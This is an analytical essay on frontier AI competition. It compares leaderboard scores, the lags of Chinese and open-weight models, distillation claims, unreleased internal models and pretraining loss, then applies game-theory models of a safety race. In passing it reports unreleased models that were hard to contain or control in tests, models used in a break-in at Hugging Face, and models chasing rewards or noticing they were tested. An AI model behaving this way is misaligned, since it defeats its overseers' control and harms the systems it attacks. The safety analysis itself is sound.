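Leads got shorter again in the autumn, and since the start of September no model has led the ECI alone for more than about three weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and led for two days, until GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Lee scored them at 164 and 166. GPT-6 Astra then led for 19 days, until Claude Opus 5.5 came out and tied with it. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week apart and also tied.

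Some of these lead changes may be noise. GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, when the margins of error were several points wide. More frequent releases also shorten leads, even if the companies are no closer in ability. Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, and a developer releasing that often may briefly take first place with a small improvement. Still, a developer that finished a better model this autumn had no good reason to expect its public lead to last until the new year.

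### Months behind the frontier

The same scores give a rough lag for each developer, counted from the day any model first scored higher than that developer's best. The lags use central scores and ignore margins of error, so differences of a month or two mean little.

| Developer | Closest, November 2025 to November 2026 | Furthest behind in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the lead for much of the period | Up to about three months, summer 2026 |
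| Anthropic | In the lead or tied from September 2026 | Two and a half to six months, early February 2026 |
| Google | In the lead twice, for 23 and 14 days | Six to seven months, late September 2026 |

OpenAI's longest period behind is also the least certain, because the three best models that summer scored within a point of one another. They were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

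The range for Anthropic depends on whether two nearly equal scores count as a tie. Its best model in early February was Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.89, and GPT-5 had reached 150.00 the previous August. Anthropic had been behind only since Gemini 3 Pro came out in November if the scores are treated as tied, but was six months behind if they aren't. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 closed almost the whole gap in a day.

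Google's fall was more real. The company led in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had nothing clearly better until Gemini 4 Argon went to partners on 30 September. The frontier had been above Google's level since March, and Argon cut Google's lag behind it to about four weeks.

By this count, Meta was about two months behind in April 2026, when Muse Spark reached a level that the frontier had passed on 5 February. SpaceXAI's last ECI score is too old to use, but on the Artificial Analysis index, its Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol about a month after OpenAI released that model. The results from version 5 suggest that both companies were further behind by late October, but those results can't be converted into months.

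### Chinese and open-weight models

Estimates of how far Chinese developers are behind range from almost nothing to more than a year. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the one between open-weight and closed models, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are not open-weight.

| Comparison with the leader | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
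| Chinese models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months and 8 points on average |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months, 11 points |
| Best open-weight model, Artificial Analysis version 4.3 | October 2026 | 3 points |
| Same comparison, version 5 | October 2026 | 12 points, or 26 counting only published weights |
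| Best Chinese model, Arena votes | March 2026 | 2.7%, or about 39 rating points |

The scores don't support the near-halving of the gap that the first two rows suggest. Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025 puts the best Chinese models at about 145 and Gemini 3 Pro at 154, a gap of about 9 points. On 1 May 2026, the best open-weight model was 7.8 points behind the leader. The four-month figure also depends on a generous standard for catching up, and the stricter one gives six months. The seven-month average covers a longer period, including the year in which GPT-4 had no equal. Throughout the longer period, every model at the frontier of the ECI was American.

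The gap looks smallest in Arena ratings. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded from these ratings that the gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed, with the best American model 2.7% ahead. At that lead, the American model would win about 56% of comparisons with the best Chinese model, though easy requests can hide a large difference in ability.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made it seem plausible that the leading developers were nearly equal on harder tests too. It scored 57, third overall. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) noted that the top three models came from three different developers and were three points apart. On that evidence, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had caught up with OpenAI, whose model scored 59.

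A sceptic could argue that Kimi did well partly because of which tests were in the index, since its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell much further behind the leader on version 5. Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the top score to 65, which is 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Moonshot had promised to publish the model's full weights by 4 November.

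The individual tests give some support to both sides.

| Test, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 67% | below 67% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 45% | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 37% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 34% | 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code a maintainer would accept) | 25.5% | 46% |

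Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on command-line tasks but scored little more than half as much as the leaders on scientific work and code quality. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 28% on FrontierCode, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, but only 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science. A company that wants a cheap coding assistant could reasonably say that Chinese developers have caught up with Google's October model, but a physics laboratory would see a wide gap.

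Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would mean the ECI understates how far behind those models are. The drop on version 5 fits that explanation, although the new index also contains harder tasks. The tests on Epoch AI's own work are better evidence, because no developer could have trained on those tasks in advance. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on defined tasks such as coding and data analysis but fell short on open-ended ones, while open-weight models struggled even with the defined tasks. The sample was small, with 11 tasks from one office.

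The gap in cybersecurity is especially relevant to safety because anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's supervision. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. These results apply to DeepSeek, not to Chinese developers in general. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek V3.1, the newest model CAISI tested, scored about 139, while an Alibaba model from the previous month scored 145. Judging all Chinese developers by DeepSeek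 that autumn would have overstated their distance from GPT-5 by more than half.

### How followers catch up

A follower has an advantage because the leader has already shown that a level of capability is possible and often roughly how to reach it. Published research, staff who move between companies, computing power, and the leader's own model help the follower reach the same level.

Research can spread a new idea among developers within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it didn't publish the full method. DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. R1 scored about 139 on Epoch AI's ECI, compared with 137 for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, and 143 for the full o1, released in December 2024.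 DeepSeek had therefore passed o1-mini about four months after its release, and other developers could use DeepSeek's paper to train their own reasoning models.

Staff who change companies bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new Superintelligence Labs, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a model about two months behind the frontier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so hiring alone doesn't explain how close it came.

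Computing power matters, but a follower doesn't need to use as much of it as the leader did. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train each model.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 × 10²⁴ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 × 10²⁴ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150 |
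| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of its score using about an eleventh of the computation. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the pattern holds even if they are wrong by a factor of two or three. Better methods can make up for a large shortage of hardware when a developer is trying to match a level that another has already reached. Going beyond that level may take far more hardware, because the first developer to get there also has to run the experiments that fail.

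The last method is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A follower sends the leader's model a very large number of requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a small model behave like a large one. Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from doing it with Claude.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing so on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

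If the account is accurate, some followers are copying the frontier almost as soon as it becomes public. However, the account comes from a competitor of all three companies, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much any model improved. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, which seems too little to explain its position. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are also uneven in a way that simple copying wouldn't explain, since it beat every Claude model on command-line tasks.

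Distillation can narrow a lag but is unlikely to eliminate it. The follower has to wait until it can use the leader's model, then collect its answers and train on them, while the leader works on the next model. If a developer keeps its best model private, rivals can't distill it, although they may still learn from the developer's papers and former staff.

### Which developers are near-equals

A gap matters less if one ordinary release could close it. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6 more than Claude Opus 5.5 (which had risen to 59 by then), and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 9 more than Gemini 4 Argon. Only 4 points separate the highest of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the lowest, which is smaller than any of these gains, so the three are nearly equal in general capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are also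 level on the ECI, and their September models were level in cybersecurity.

In October, when Artificial Analysis last compared all the developers, Meta and SpaceXAI were at least 15 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index. Either would need two or three good releases to catch up, and the leaders would have to not improve in the meantime. Both are much closer on office projects, where Meta's Muse Wonder and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 were within about 60 rating points of Google's newest model.

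Moonshot AI nearly matches the leading American developers on command-line tasks, and Chinese developers as a group nearly match them in Arena's user votes. Chinese developers are further behind in scientific work and cybersecurity. The first premise of the mutual-restraint argument is that at least two developers have similar models and neither can count on pulling away. This holds for the public models of three American companies, but not yet between American and Chinese developers for the capabilities that worry safety researchers most.

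## Unreleased models and what public scores miss

Public rankings can compare only the models that outsiders can use. After training a model, a developer tests it and adds safeguards, often while its own staff work with it. Customers get it weeks or months later, if at all. Two companies with equally capable products can therefore have unreleased models that differ widely in capability, as Alder and Birch did. If their unreleased models were equally capable but Birch spent two months longer than Alder on safety tests, Birch's products would always seem about two months behind.

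Google's brief lead on the Artificial Analysis index this autumn may be an example. Claude Fable 5.2 ended that lead, but Anthropic had had a stronger unreleased model since September, according to its own measurements. Unless that model was unusually weak on the index's tests, Google never surpassed Anthropic's best model during that time.

### Evidence on unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some want to keep future frontier models internal, and others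 want to stop training new ones.

People who talk to a reporter because they are alarmed may not be typical of the staff, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But some of what these models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If releases slow but training doesn't, public scores will fall further behind the developers' best models.

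On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic scores models on its own version of the ECI, which builds on Epoch AI's code and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores aren't comparable with the public ECI. The figures below come from an account of Kaplan's article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

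| Month in 2026 | Public Claude model | Unreleased Claude model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 (Fable 5.1, out on 1 September) | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The November model is the strongest one that Anthropic's staff now use. It leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, more than the 4.7 points that Anthropic gained between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, discusses a METR chart on which Anthropic's models improved by 29 points a year on the same index. At that pace, 6.9 points is a little under three months of progress. Two unreleased models on the chart differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of those models.

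Staff can also use a model far more heavily than customers can. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours, according to Parekh. A customer who uses a $200 monthly plan to its limit gets about 3 million in the same time. So even if a company released its best model, its researchers could still use it in ways that most customers couldn't afford.

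In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, 3 points below Fable 5.2. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup, which probably favours Claude. Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's best unreleased model. If that model is 7 points better than GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic leads by 3 points among unreleased models, the same as among public ones. If it is 15 points better, OpenAI leads by 5. If it is barely better, Anthropic leads by nearly 10.

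### Pretraining loss and perplexity

OpenAI's chart of how well its models predict text gives a different kind of number for its unreleased model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Researchers then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. For each token, they record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, written $p_i$ below. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

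$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose Alder and Birch test their models on the same three words, and each word is one token.

| | Alder's model | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first word | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third word | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 3.2 |

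A lower loss is better. On average, Alder's model has the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.2 equally likely words, compared with 3.2 for Birch's. The loss is also called "log-perplexity", the term on OpenAI's chart.

The result depends on how a model splits text. The losses on Alder's three words total 2.41 before averaging. If its model split the same words into six tokens and the total stayed the same, the average loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, although the model would be no better at predicting the words. The choice of text matters too, because some kinds are much more predictable than others.

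*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed on 22 November that developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. According to 机器之心, Pachocki favors loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and is available before the later, riskier stage of training.

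### The two companies' figures

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.313 (Claude 1) |
| Mid-2024 | 0.904 (GPT-4o) | 0.279 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Latest public model, November 2026 | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.237 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Best unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's numbers can't usefully be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tested its models on its own text (OpenAI used its own code) and their models may split text differently. So although Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, its models aren't necessarily three times better, and OpenAI's improvement of 0.029 between the last two rows isn't meaningfully larger than Anthropic's 0.012.

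Each company's figures can still be compared with its own earlier ones. Fable 5.2 came out about three months after Anthropic first reached nearly the same loss, 0.238, with an unreleased model in August. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's unreleased model is a little over two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

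That estimate is only as reliable as the trend behind it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once, in a model from around March. If so, the fast pace may not last, and a lead of 0.029 could soon correspond to much more than two months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but points out that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text and may not have corrected for a change, made after GPT-4, in how its models split text.

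### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This drawback also affects any attempt to use loss to judge which developer is ahead.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
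|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of that gain. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. A rival who saw only OpenAI's losses would have concluded that the company made little progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, a period in which it released its first reasoning models.

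In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress loss doesn't measure. Ivanov measured each model's loss on the same text, corrected for differences in how the models split it, then fitted a line to predict a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (35% to 75%) wouldn't show up in loss. The results were similar for code and web pages, which weakens another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI tested its models only on code. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

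Pachocki's post came before these objections but partly addresses the first one, because it suggests limits based on loss "and other measurements". It doesn't specify how to combine these measurements.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change the last steps of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, all without hurting the product customers pay for. Understating a score on an index of useful tasks would hurt the developer more, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about a good one. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. The published figures are probably honest for now, since neither company gains much by looking weak, but both would gain from it if a limit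 depended on those figures.

The third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is the riskier way to gain capability. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for its models, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Four of its recent models went through reinforcement learning at the same time, and the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to notice that it was being tested.

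OpenAI's counterargument rests on its finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which researchers rely on to spot bad behaviour. Kaplan accepts the finding but says the models used as monitors also improve. Neither company has evidence that settles the matter.

### Public and private benchmarks

Released models can also look closer in capability than they are, because developers can prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are private. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

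On each benchmark, the researchers marked a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model passing a level and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The results combine about 110 such measurements.

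When an open-weight model passes several capability levels at once, the lags for all of them end together, including long-running lags for levels well below the model's own score. The average lag can then overstate how far behind that model is. This happens on both public and private tests, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Other weaknesses do affect that difference, and most exaggerate it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. The questions in two others, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, pass through the closed developers' own systems during testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. Several public benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported themselves. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so open-weight models may simply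 be worse at reasoning. Few benchmarks had been run on every important model, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measurements to keep, and they overruled it only to include more.

The true factor may therefore be smaller than two, but these problems probably don't explain all of it. Open-weight models also fell further behind when Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests in October. The AI newsletter Interconnects presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, but calls it naive to credit their position to that alone. The WeirdML team speculates that the gap in real work is even larger, because developers of closed models have more business customers to learn from.

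A model that lags by eight months can still do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### What rivals can know about each other

OpenAI's and Anthropic's best unreleased models are probably still close in capability. The companies' public models are roughly tied, and each company's best unreleased model seems to be two or three months ahead of its latest public one. But the OpenAI estimate comes from loss on its own code, and the Anthropic estimate comes from its own benchmarks and text. If either is off by a few months, one company could be a full release ahead. Google has published no comparable figures, so there is even less reason to assume that its unreleased models are level with the other two companies'.

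The companies don't seem to know much more about each other's unreleased models. Kaplan, who runs the science at OpenAI's closest rival, had no capability score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", which implies that they knew less before. Training compute is no substitute for a capability score. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a much weaker model.

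Rivals can assess released models much more easily than unreleased ones. Anthropic can run its private tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, and any developer can download an open-weight model and give it questions that its makers have never seen. Inflated public scores are therefore more likely to mislead customers, journalists and governments than to mislead competitors.

OpenAI and Anthropic could compare their unreleased models by measuring each model's loss on the same text, correcting for differences in tokenization, as Ivanov did with open-weight models. This would show whose pretraining is ahead, but not what each company had added through reinforcement learning, which accounted for most of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

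## Why close competition may weaken safety

The argument that close competition leads to a race to the bottom on safety has four premises.

1. Arriving first pays more than arriving second.
2. Safety work costs speed.
3. Part of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than its developer, so the developer gives that harm too little weight.
4. No developer can rely on the others to be careful, so one that slows down alone may just lose its place.

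When developers are close in capability, a short delay can change which one leads. If Birch were three years behind Alder, Alder could test for two months and keep its lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this argument. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, $c$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of $c - s$ wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

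Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, $\Delta$:

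$$s_{\text{top}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives complete safety.

To see why, suppose Alder leads Birch by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. Birch can win by choosing a level just under 0.4, and winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting Alder win is worth only 0.25 (a 0.5 chance that Alder succeeds times the 0.5 that Birch gets if it does). So Birch undercuts Alder, and Alder has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. This stops when Alder reaches 0.2, because Birch would then have to go below 0.1 to win, and winning would be worth no more than the 0.1 it gets from letting Alder win.

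When no team has a lead, the formula gives a safety level of zero. That is too extreme to describe OpenAI and Anthropic, which are tied on the ECI and still test their models before release. The formula gives this result because it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model, so that a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory.

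Solving the model's equations for two tied teams with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5 for both if cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 69%. If the same cut would raise it only to 60%, both teams choose complete safety. Close rivals therefore race to the bottom only if small cuts in safety greatly improve their odds of winning.

Neither model can predict how safe a real company will be. The lead $\Delta$ is on the same scale as the safety level, and nobody knows how to convert a gap in ECI points or months to that scale.

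### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, so a higher $\mu$ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking.

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
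|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team then can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or ruin its chances in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team takes risks if the next one is close behind.

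Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team taking risks will win.

The information result is a problem for the mutual-restraint argument, which needs rivals to understand each other's work. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a more mixed effect in their model, where rivals who learn how far apart they are cut corners if the gap is small but relax if it is large. On average, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads almost decide the race. However, that average includes many races with a wide gap, so it offers little reassurance about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose public models are already close.

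Secrecy is also dangerous because it can lead rivals to overestimate each other and rush. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. OpenAI and Anthropic know little about each other's unreleased models and could make the same mistake.

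### Whether arriving first pays more

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give several reasons why the first company to offer a technology may benefit. It can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and staff before its rivals do. But a later company can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They accept that AI may have no first-mover advantage, in which case companies would have much less reason to race.

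The short leads of autumn 2026 are evidence for both sides on whether competition for customers pushes developers to release quickly. Holding first place for three weeks can't be worth very much in itself. But when leads are short, a developer that delays a release can lose its lead. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two months later, the model would have appeared six weeks after an equally good model from Anthropic and six days before a better one.

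The premise is more plausible for the race to self-improving AI, where the winner might gain a permanent lead. If a company or government believes this, the belief can affect safety even if it's wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who couldn't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI.

### Whether safety costs speed

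Some safety work slows a developer down. Tests can delay a release by weeks, and chips running safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time. Other safety work improves the product, since few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashed, however fast it was.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model both possibilities. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

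$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power spent on performance, $p$, and on safety, $s$. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so $s = 4$ means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. The most important constant is $\theta$, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

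If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and $\theta$ is 0.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance raises its chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to about 83%. If $\theta$ is 2, the chance falls to about 74%, because the danger added by higher performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety spending. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore makes a race between identical developers safer if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$, and more dangerous if it is above.

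The effect of closeness also depends on $\theta$. When the trade-off is steep, helping a weaker developer catch up makes both less careful. When there is little or no trade-off, both can stay careful even if they are equally capable, and a wider gap may do more harm by leading the weaker one to take risks. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples, but did not prove that they hold in general.

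Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier AI, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work. In Anthropic's automated audit, the models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which hints that good behaviour and capability can improve together. But a model that can break into computers needs stronger safeguards than one that can't, however well it behaves.

### Who pays for the harm

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that unsafe products cost their makers a lot. Customers avoid products they believe are dangerous, injured people can sue, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market.

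Customer pressure, lawsuits and regulation are all weaker safeguards for AI. Customers can't inspect a model for hidden faults, and even its developer may not know how likely it is to fail. Many of the people it harms may never have used it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A lawsuit can't take more money than a company has, so the threat of one gives the company no extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move to countries with looser ones. Askell and colleagues were writing when very little law dealt specifically with AI, but most of these problems would remain under stricter laws.

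Better liability rules wouldn't end the race by themselves. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the winner loses its whole prize if it causes a disaster, yet the leader still cuts safety when a rival is close. At an enmity of 1, the losing teams get nothing whether the winner succeeds or fails, so the winner's carelessness doesn't harm them. The fear of losing is therefore enough to start the race, though harm to others makes it worse.

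### How much each incentive adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much each incentive contributes. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. Gan takes the main assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

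The central quantity is the "hurdle", the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, $H$, where the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. For a racing company, the hurdle has three parts:

$$\text{hurdle} = r + (N-1)r + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

| Part | What it represents | Size, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, $r$ | Money is worth slightly less the later it comes | 0.25 |
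| Hazard externality, $(N-1)r$ | Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50 |
| Contest, $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ | Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize | 7.5 |
| Total | | about 8.3 |

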